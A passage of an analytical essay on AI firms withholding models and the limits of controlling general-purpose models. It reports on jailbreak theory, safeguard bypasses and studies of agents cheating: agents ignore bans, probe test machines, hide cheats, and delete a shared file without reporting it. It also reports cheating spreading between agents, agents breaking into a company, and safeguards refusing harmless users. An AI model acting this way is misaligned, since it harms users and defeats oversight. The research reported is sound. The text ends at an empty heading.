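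Later evidence supports the warning about sexual images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable image models adapted to depict particular people. About 96% of them targeted women, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. But a closed model protects people only if its developer uses the control it has kept. xAI hosted Grok and could have restricted it at any time, yet Grok still produced a large number of sexualised images.

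Counts of known cases may understate the misuse of open models. Anthropic could discover and report the attack that used Claude, but someone who misuses a private copy of a model leaves no record with its developer.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In Anthropic's case, the customer demanding more control was the US military, whereas advocates of user control often have in mind an individual or a small business that depends on a powerful company.

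Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

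The Pentagon had issued separate designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the court considered it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

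On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

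According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the September majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) takes the ruling to mean that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Even a supplier with no hostile intent could cause such interference, because an updated model might refuse a task that the previous version performed, and a commander might discover this during an operation.

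Each power that lets a developer prevent harm can therefore expose a customer who depends on the model:

| What the developer can do | Harm it can prevent | What the customer risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | Uses the developer considers dangerous | The model refuses a lawful task |
| **Observe** | Misuse that would otherwise stay hidden | The developer learns confidential plans |
| **Correct** | Repeated harm from a known fault | The model changes without the customer's agreement |
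| **Withdraw** | Further harm from a dangerous model | The customer loses a tool it depends on |

A customer can reduce these risks without receiving full control. It could run the model on isolated computers, where the developer cannot observe or alter it. Its contract could also fix one version for several years and require notice before any change. But these measures would not have settled the dispute over weapons and surveillance, because Anthropic objected to how the Pentagon might use Claude, however reliably it worked.

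With open weights, the Pentagon would not have had to worry about Anthropic changing or withdrawing the model, but Anthropic could have done little to enforce its two restrictions. The people a mass surveillance system watches are not its users, so they gain nothing when control passes from the developer to the user. They lose whatever protection the developer's terms gave them and have to rely on courts and legislators to restrain the government.

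## Whether control is the real reason

Firms that hold a model back often say they cannot yet control it well enough, but they may have other reasons they are less willing to publicise. Critics say that Google was protecting its search advertising, that Apple had nothing that worked, and that Anthropic wanted attention or was short of computers. Control was the real reason if the firm would have released the same model with perfect control over it, whether it wanted that control to protect its own name or the public.

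The explanations cannot be tested by experiment, but they lead to different predictions. If lack of control is the deciding reason a firm holds back a model, release should follow when control improves, for example through better safeguards or fewer failures. If competition is decisive, the firm should release its model after a rival's launch even without such improvements. A firm seeking publicity would be expected to announce its restraint prominently and lose little money by it.

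The other explanations concern practical obstacles. A company protecting its advertising should hold back even an accurate chatbot until it knows how to earn money from it. A company without a working product should keep changing its plans, then release once it has built or bought something better. A company short of computing capacity should release once it gets more computers or its model needs less computing to run.

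### Google and search advertising

Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside its search results, and a chatbot that answers the question gives them less reason to click. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, made this argument on a podcast in December 2022, saying Google did not really want people to "just get the answer to every problem". TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* quotes him and adds that advertisements fit awkwardly into a conversation, so Google would have had a problem even if its chatbot were always right.

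Levie was an outsider reasoning from Google's incentives. Gaurav Nemade, the first product manager of Google's chatbot LaMDA, told TheWrap that Google "thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation". Jeff Dean gave the staff a similar explanation that month. This is better evidence than Levie's reasoning, though an executive would be unlikely to tell employees that the company was holding back a good product to protect its revenue.

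Google's later conduct fits both motives. It launched its chatbot Bard separately from search and without advertisements. When it began testing AI-written answers in search in May 2023, it kept advertising slots on the page. Its revenue from search and related services rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024, so any fear for the business was exaggerated, at least in the short run, though executives in 2022 could not have known that.

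Competition best explains when Google released its chatbot. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer known for claiming that LaMDA was sentient, predicted in December 2022 that if ChatGPT became a real threat, Google would "bite the bullet and release LaMDA". About two months later, Google announced Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. Lemoine was wrong that LaMDA would easily beat ChatGPT, but his forecast is still better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. The forecast does not show why Google had waited, because a rival's success gives a company more reason to launch whether it had been protecting its advertising business or its reputation.

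### Apple's missing product

In April 2025 The Information published *How Apple Fumbled Siri's AI Makeover*, Wayne Ma's investigation into the delayed version of Siri. According to a former employee, Siri's leaders considered building two language models, a small one on the phone to set alarms and a large one in the cloud for harder jobs such as booking a car. They then chose a single large cloud model, although Apple had earlier moved most of Siri's software onto the phone for privacy. The plans kept changing, and some frustrated employees left.

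heise online's *Siri chaos* summarises more of the investigation. Employees reportedly called the AI and machine-learning group "AIMLess". Some of the features in Apple's June 2024 demonstration were reportedly not real, and the demonstration surprised members of the Siri team itself. On their test devices, only the new visual design worked. If this is right, control cannot have been the main reason for the delay, because Apple had not yet built what it was supposedly holding back.

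Apple disputed the charge. In June 2025 Craig Federighi, its software chief, told The Wall Street Journal that the company had filmed working software with a real language model. Both accounts could be partly true if a few engineers had a fragile prototype that most of the team had never seen.

The investigation also found some caution in the Siri teams, which were reportedly unwilling to take enough risks. But John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of AI, reportedly doubted at first that chatbots were useful enough, which is a reason to ignore a technology rather than to control it. Stratechery's *Apple AI’s Platform Pivot Potential* finds a similar lack of interest in Apple's calls with investors. On three calls in 2023, the company repeated much the same line about being "thoughtful" with AI, and Tim Cook did not confirm that it was working on generative AI until November.

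The 2023 investigation that reported Apple's worry about control also gave other reasons for Siri's problems. *Turmoil Behind Siri*, a blog post that collects coverage of the investigation, quotes its finding of "organizational dysfunction and a lack of ambition". The team building Apple's headset was so disappointed with Siri that it considered making its own voice controls. If Siri could not satisfy colleagues who wanted simple commands, Apple had good reason not to let it hold long conversations, apart from any worry about control.

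Poor control of a language model can also be poor engineering. A version of Siri that failed a fifth to a third of the time was both unpredictable and unfinished. Stratechery discusses whether Apple was less competent than its rivals or had chosen a harder problem, and takes seriously Willison's suggestion that hidden instructions in emails could hijack the new Siri. If that was the obstacle, a better-run company might have been stuck too. Apple released Siri AI only after it had changed the team's leader, rebuilt the assistant and obtained a version of Google's model. That sequence is at least as consistent with Apple lacking a working product as with Apple demanding control.

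### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics already suspected in 2019 that OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2 as marketing. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making its work harder to reproduce. OpenAI lost little by withholding the model, since it was not yet selling language models. A month after the announcement, it set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. The publicity may have helped attract that investment, but OpenAI had other research to show investors, and Microsoft also gained a large customer for its cloud computing.

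Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, argues in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic repeated the trick, which he calls "scare, hype, release". He points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement before they helped found Anthropic. Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after it warned about Mythos Preview. Two months later, as customers were starting to limit their spending on AI, the company added safeguards and released a model of the same class. The release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

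The valuation is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors had another reason to pay more. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, before the company announced Mythos Preview on April 7.

The technology writer and investor Om Malik (2026) argues in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* that a company that admits its product is dangerous looks honest, so people stop asking it for proof. In what he calls "controlled revelation", every statement may be defensible, but the company chooses which ones people hear. But almost any behaviour fits this theory. If Anthropic had kept quiet about the danger, critics could have accused it of a cover-up. Outsiders could also check some of what the company said. Amodei said the model had found 271 new flaws in Firefox, and the browser's developers were in a position to contradict him.

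Some security specialists took the warning seriously. Alex Stamos, an executive at the security company Corridor, called the restricted programme "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The article's writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Willison, who did not have access to the model, also found the risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. Their opinions make it less likely that Anthropic invented the danger, but do not establish its motive, since a true warning can also be good advertising.

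The cost of the restraint would be a better test, but people disagree about how large it was. The podcaster Rob Wiblin thought Anthropic was giving up a great deal, since the model could probably raise its annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Wiblin did not explain this figure, and that Anthropic may have been building excitement for a model that was not ready to sell. The summary of a filmed interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), reports that Amodei said releasing the model would have helped the company commercially, but he had an obvious interest in saying so.

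The warnings may have harmed Anthropic in another way. It released Fable 5, the public version, on June 9, and within days the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled the model for every customer to comply. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns. When a company tells officials its technology is dangerous, they may believe it and restrict the technology, although Anthropic may not have expected this response when it issued its warning in April.

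Others suspect a political aim. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through states such as California, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Anthropic had supported a California law that makes large AI companies publish their safety procedures. But the law applies to Anthropic too, so it does not burden only its rivals.

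### A shortage of computers

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Anthropic. In March 2026 the company accidentally made public a draft blog post about Mythos. According to The Information, Anthropic wrote in the draft that the model was "very expensive" to serve and that the company would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic wrote this before it announced the restriction, so it was not answering critics.

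Anthropic was certainly short of capacity. Its annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in two months, and a lack of servers was making its service less reliable. It scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Amodei said the company had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, whereas revenue that tripled every quarter would grow about 80-fold (3⁴ = 81). He thought finding more capacity "might just take a month or two".

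Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the meantime, Anthropic signed large computing deals, and The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* reports that some observers think these deals made the release possible. Anthropic replied that safety was its only motive for the restriction, according to Lee (2026) in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*. That is hard to accept in full, because Anthropic's own draft gave cost as a reason to delay general release.

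But a shortage does not explain why Anthropic allowed its partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. It could have rationed access with a high price or a waiting list and let customers use the model for anything. A shortage also does not explain the safeguards on Fable 5, which pass risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable, so the safeguards saved little computing power, and they annoyed customers whose harmless requests they caught.

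If Anthropic was short of computing capacity, it could not have served all the extra customers, so holding back lost it less revenue than Wiblin supposed. A shortage would therefore also make it more plausible that Anthropic held back for publicity.

Anthropic had said in April that it was waiting for safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". In June Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, told Nolan that confidence in the new safeguards was "very much" why it was releasing the model then. The control explanation predicts this order of events. However, Anthropic had set no measurable standard in April, so it could decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Someone found a way round them soon after the launch. Anthropic said that the method, as demonstrated to it, had exposed only minor flaws that were already known.

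Some of the safeguards also protected Anthropic's business. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 also hands over requests that look like attempts to copy it through distillation. At launch, Anthropic secretly made Fable less useful to people developing advanced language models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. After criticism, it agreed to tell users when this happened.

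Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for the cynics but accepts that the cautious release was justified. It argues that Anthropic sincerely believes in its safety reasons, and that each resulting policy also "happens to be great for business". If so, looking for insincerity will not reveal much, but a company that believes its reasons may still examine them less carefully when they are profitable.

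### Comparing the four cases

In the most recent case, OpenAI had something to lose by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month and two more models the week before, so customers already had something new to buy.

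The news came out through a newspaper report, which counts against a publicity stunt. But OpenAI confirmed it and published its proposal for safer training the same day. When GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, it had returned to roughly the standard of GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 about a week earlier, so both control and competition can explain the timing.

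| Case | Did control improve before release? | Had a rival just launched? | Was the restraint public and cheap? | Did another obstacle disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google's chatbot** | Unknown; no clear sign | Yes, ChatGPT | Partly public; cheap until ChatGPT appeared | No; Bard had no advertisements |
| **Apple's Siri** | Probably; new failure rate unknown | No; rivals were years ahead | Public but embarrassing | Yes; Apple had a new model and a rebuilt product |
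| **Mythos Preview** | Yes, though someone soon got round the safeguards | None known | Public; cost unknown | Yes; Anthropic had more computing capacity |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | Apparently, in GPT-6.2 | Yes, Claude Fable 5.2 | Public; cost unknown | Unknown |

Google's is the only release that clearly followed a rival's launch without a visible improvement in control. Mythos Preview fits the control explanation best, because Anthropic stated its condition for release in advance and no rival had forced it to act. But the safeguards and the extra computers arrived in the same nine weeks, so we cannot tell from the dates which mattered more.

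### What the public record leaves out

A firm may have more than one real reason for holding back a model. If Anthropic needed both safeguards and servers before it could release Mythos to everyone, each was a real reason to wait. People within a company can also support the same delay for different reasons. A security researcher may fear attacks while a finance director worries about the cost of running the model, and the company may publish only the researcher's reason.

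Executives also choose among these reasons when they look back, as Google's Sundar Pichai and Apple's Mike Rockwell may have done. Former employees have their own biases. Statements made before the outcome, such as Anthropic's leaked draft and Lemoine's forecast, deserve more weight.

The public also hears about only some of the models that companies hold back. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was the first model it had published a system card for without putting it on general sale, so any model it shelved earlier would have no published card. Even Mythos first became public through a leak.

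Nobody can say how often control is the real reason companies shelve models without knowing how many they shelve unannounced. In a hypothetical case, companies shelve 5 models because they are dangerous and 15 because they are disappointing or too expensive. If they announce 4of the dangerous ones and only 1 of the others, danger will appear to explain 80% of the decisions when it explains 25%. The bias could also run the other way, since a company might hide a dangerous model to avoid alarming regulators.

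Outsiders can have little evidence by which to judge even a publicised case. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects scientists' comments on GPT-6.1 Astra. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the halt but said that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". Fazl Barez of Oxford University wanted independent oversight of such decisions. An overseer with access to a company's records could see the reasons its staff gave at the time, including their reasons for holding back models the public has never heard of.

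## Whether a model with many uses can be tightly constrained

Even if a firm uses the difficulty of controlling its model as an excuse for holding it back, the model may still be hard to control. Researchers have used both proofs and measurements to study how tightly a general-purpose language model can be constrained.

### Why generality makes control hard

The argument from generality comes from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic. They noticed that developers could predict a large model's average performance well but its particular abilities badly. As a developer adds data, computing power and parameters, the model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. Developers can use this curve to plan their spending, but not to predict which tasks the model will be able to do.

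One example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

Part of that jump may come from the scoring, because a sum counts as correct only if every digit is. If a model gets each of three digits right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right with probability p³. An improvement from 43% to 93% per digit would raise the score from 8% to 80%. A developer that tracked accuracy on single digits might have seen the ability coming, but it would need to know which dangerous ability to track before it could do the same there.

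Some abilities go unnoticed because nobody has tried to use them. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models descriptions of criminal defendants from Florida and asked which would reoffend, a task they thought no language model should perform. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial tool built for the purpose. When the description included race, the model was 2.21 times as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Because the model hadn't been trained for this task, nobody would have thought to check whether its predictions were fair.

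A general model given a narrow purpose may still be usable for other things. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, trained GPT-3 further for role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to more or less all of GPT-3 through the game.

The same knowledge can also serve good and bad ends. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that by 2025 all the leading models AISI tested outperformed human experts at working out why a laboratory experiment had failed. That skill helps vaccine researchers and would also help someone trying to grow a pathogen.

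Generality mainly makes it harder for a developer to predict and limit what its model does, so the argument counts more against firms that insist on predicting a model's behavior before release than against firms willing to fix problems afterwards.

### What no developer can guarantee

Some kinds of control are impossible in principle. No developer can test every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token requests, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but a developer can still test only a tiny fraction of the meaningful ones. A safeguard based only on the wording of a request, as in the Fable example, also cannot distinguish an attacker from a defender.

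Training a model to behave well also has limits, although the proof depends on several assumptions. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's behaviour as a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a part that behaves badly, P₊ is a part that behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Training makes α smaller. The prompt then changes the balance between the two parts, so the same model can write a polite letter or an insulting one.

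Wolf and colleagues proved that if α is above zero, some input will make the model behave almost entirely like its bad part. A smaller α may require a longer input, but not much longer, because the length guaranteed to be enough grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Cutting α from one in a million to one in a billion increases that part of the length by just 50%. Giving the model standing instructions to behave well, or generating several answers and keeping the best, can increase the necessary length further, but neither removes the problem.

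The proof assumes that the good and bad parts are different enough for text to shift the balance between them, and that the bad part stays bad whatever the input. It also assumes that the weights do not change during use and that users can submit inputs of any length they need. When Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the model lost its good behaviour at roughly the rate they expected. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so they used a specially trained model as a substitute for the bad part.

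Even if all the proof's assumptions hold, the input it shows to exist may be hard to find. A developer can limit the length of requests or close the account of someone who keeps trying to find one. It can also add a filter outside the model that checks each answer before the user sees it. The filter may be another language model with weaknesses of its own, but an attacker has to get past both the model and the filter. The proof does not cover these measures, so it shows a limit on training rather than on control as a whole.

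The proof also does not rule out reducing α to zero by ensuring that the model never learns the dangerous material. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering data before training had worked as a selective safeguard for open protein models. However, the protection did not necessarily survive further training, which anyone with the weights can do.

Later theory concerns average behaviour rather than the worst case. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates how much a model's behaviour can improve on average for a given amount of change to the original model. Generating several answers and keeping the best comes close to that limit. A model could therefore have nearly the best possible average and still fail badly on a few inputs.

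### How strong safeguards are today

AISI has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested, but doing so has become much harder for some of them. It compared two leading systems released six months apart by having experts pose as attackers seeking help with biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that worked on the first system across a range of harmful requests. The second system took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent a method.

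That is about 40 times as much effort, but it compares only two systems, in one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found much less progress in other subjects and for open-weight models, and simple, widely known methods still worked against some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably safer. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI concluded that the effort a company put into its defences mattered most.

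Later results also vary widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, includes a November 2026 contest in which people tried to make 24 models misbehave. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about six to have an even chance of success against the least resistant model and about 231 against the most resistant. A developer that hosts its model is much more likely to notice 231 suspicious attempts than six.

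### How often agents ignore their instructions

Instructions are the cheapest way to steer a model, and often the only way available to a business customer. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how well they work. Each of 22 models attempted 23 hacking exercises three times: once with no mention of cheating, once with a short ban on it, and once with a detailed list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, then checked all 1,518 attempts individually.

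The strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed at least one exercise by cheating, and four cheated more under a ban. Each model made only 23 attempts under each set of instructions, so chance results in one or two attempts might explain some of those four increases, but chance is less likely to explain the average reduction. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test, so banning one shortcut may lead a model to try another.

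Misunderstanding cannot explain every case. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes break an instruction not to cheat while mentioning it in their written reasoning. The paper comes from MIRI, a research institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI.

AISI found cheating in all five models it examined in July 2026. It defined cheating as any action a model took to reach its goal that was outside the task or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8% (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). Users therefore cannot rely on an agent to tell them whether it broke the rules.

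Gray Swan's tracker also measures cheating in more ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

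| Model | Attempts in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** and **Claude Opus 5.5** (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** (Google) | 8.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5** (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| **Four open-weight models** | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| **Grok 4.7** (xAI) | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** (Google) | 62.8% |

These are all general-purpose models, but the worst cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, so a model can have many uses without cheating often. The exact ranking is less certain because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

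A model that does well on one test may not do well on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read, but several rivals cheated less. Cheating is also hard to measure. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that the usual judges can be unreliable, whether they are people or language models. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that software can detect when a model uses one.

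### How cheating spreads between agents

A model that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but Vaid told every agent not to write code designed to pass the faulty test.

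Of the agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling the teams that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and did not receive it.

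After a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. The reviewer had told them that the method was wrong, but the record still contained a working example of it.

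Vaid also tested larger groups, connecting 256 agents so that each could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent to always cheat. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, even though nobody labelled any of the work as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The spread could be stopped. When these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

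Handing the work to a new agent may be another simple remedy. In a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

These results come from one kind of task, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but it sometimes cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios. The experiments still show that a developer can learn too little by testing a model in isolation. The business customer who assembles a team of agents chooses what the agents can see of one another's work, so the customer may have more control over this behaviour than the developer.

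### When 1,000 failures a day are tolerable

A model that handles a billion requests a day and fails on only one in a million still fails 1,000 times a day.

The lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table is 0.8%, which is 8,000 times one in a million. However, Gray Swan chose scenarios that tempt a model to cheat, unlike most everyday requests.

Whether 1,000 failures a day are tolerable depends on what each one does. If each wastes a minute of someone's time, the daily loss is about 17 hours, which is trivial compared with the time a billion answers could save. But no sensible company would keep the service running if each failure destroyed a small firm's accounts.

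*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, draws on a website that has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents and used a language model to sort them. About 79% involved negligible or minor harm, 17.1% significant harm and 3.4% severe harm, meaning critical or irreversible damage. If the 1,000 daily failures had the same mix, about 34 a day would be severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to report a deleted database than a clumsy sentence, so the true share of severe failures may be much lower. But some users never discover that anything went wrong.

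It also matters who bears the harm. A programmer who lets an agent edit files can keep backups and decide that the time saved is worth an occasional mistake. For failures like these, a developer can reasonably publish the rate and let customers decide. It should have to meet a stricter standard for failures that harm people other than the customer, such as someone whose medical records the agent leaks, because they never agreed to the risk.

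An average failure rate can mislead in two ways. First, failures may happen together, because a faulty update to a hosted model reaches every user at once, as happened when GPT-4o began flattering people. Second, attackers do not send typical requests, so a model that fails on one ordinary request in a million could fail far more often for them. In a public contest in spring 2025 to make 22 models misbehave, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about one in 29.

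If a single failure could be catastrophic, testing is not enough. A company that handled a billion requests a day and would accept only one such failure in 10 years would need a failure rate of at most one in 3.65 trillion requests. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need about 11 trillion tests without a failure. A better safeguard would be to keep the model away from anything it could use to cause the catastrophe.

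### Gaining control by giving up generality

A developer or business customer can often constrain a model tightly by letting it do less. The main methods each give up something different:

| Method | What the firm gains | What users lose | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scripted answers** | Staff can check every answer in advance | Answers to questions nobody foresaw | The software may choose the wrong answer |
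| **Narrow features** | The firm can test one task thoroughly | The model's other abilities | The model may do that one task badly |
| **Fewer tools** | The model cannot take certain actions | Work they must now do themselves | The model may still give harmful advice |
| **Approved users** | The firm knows its users and can exclude them | Access, for anyone not approved | An honest user's agent may still misbehave |

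Scripted answers, such as those Apple's writers composed for Siri, give the most control and the least flexibility. A narrow feature falls between scripted answers and an unrestricted model, and how narrow it is depends on what the model is allowed to output. AI Dungeon had a narrow purpose, but players could type anything and receive any text in reply.

An insurance company might use a language model to sort letters among six departments. Ordinary software can reject any output that isn't the name of one of those departments. The model may still send a letter to the wrong department, but it cannot insult a customer or pay a claim, whatever the letter contains. The company has constrained the product tightly without making the model any less general.

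Limits on tools work in the same way. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang told five models to cheat and applied one fixed rule to the commands they could send to their tools. The rule cut successful cheats by about 79%. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions reduced cheating by about 74%, but those models had not been told to cheat. The two experiments differ too much for a close comparison, and Dang's comes from a company blog. Dang's result still suggests that a limit outside the model can work even when the model is trying to get round it. About a fifth of the successful cheats remained, however, so the limit has to be designed well.

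Approving users does little about behaviour risk, such as the problems that held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It also limits access to a specialised tool only until outsiders can build their own. AISI has examined whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological tools from limited information, such as a published paper.

### The cost of refusing honest users

Every safeguard that blocks harmful requests also blocks some harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one.

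Refusing that many harmless requests may be justified if the harmful ones would help someone make a biological weapon, but not if they would produce a few more junk emails. A better filter would refuse far fewer harmless requests. If it wrongly blocked only 0.1% of them, it would refuse about 11 for every harmful one it stopped.

Restrictions also hamper legitimate users more in some subjects than in others. AISI suggests that developers may find it easier to block a type of misuse that has few legitimate equivalents. Few people need detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, so a developer can refuse such requests without annoying many customers. Misuse in cybersecurity is harder to block because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things.

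Safeguards can obstruct the victim of an attack, as Hugging Face found during the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to Axios, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American models but ran into their safeguards. They got the help they needed from GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese rival, Z.ai.

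## Whether one firm's restraint matters when rivals release

If one developer turns a criminal away, the criminal can try another, as Hugging Face's staff did when American models refused to help them. If a rival offers the same abilities with weaker safeguards, a careful firm may lose customers without making anyone safer.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, concluded that AI companies must coordinate to slow down.

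### A race in which caution costs speed

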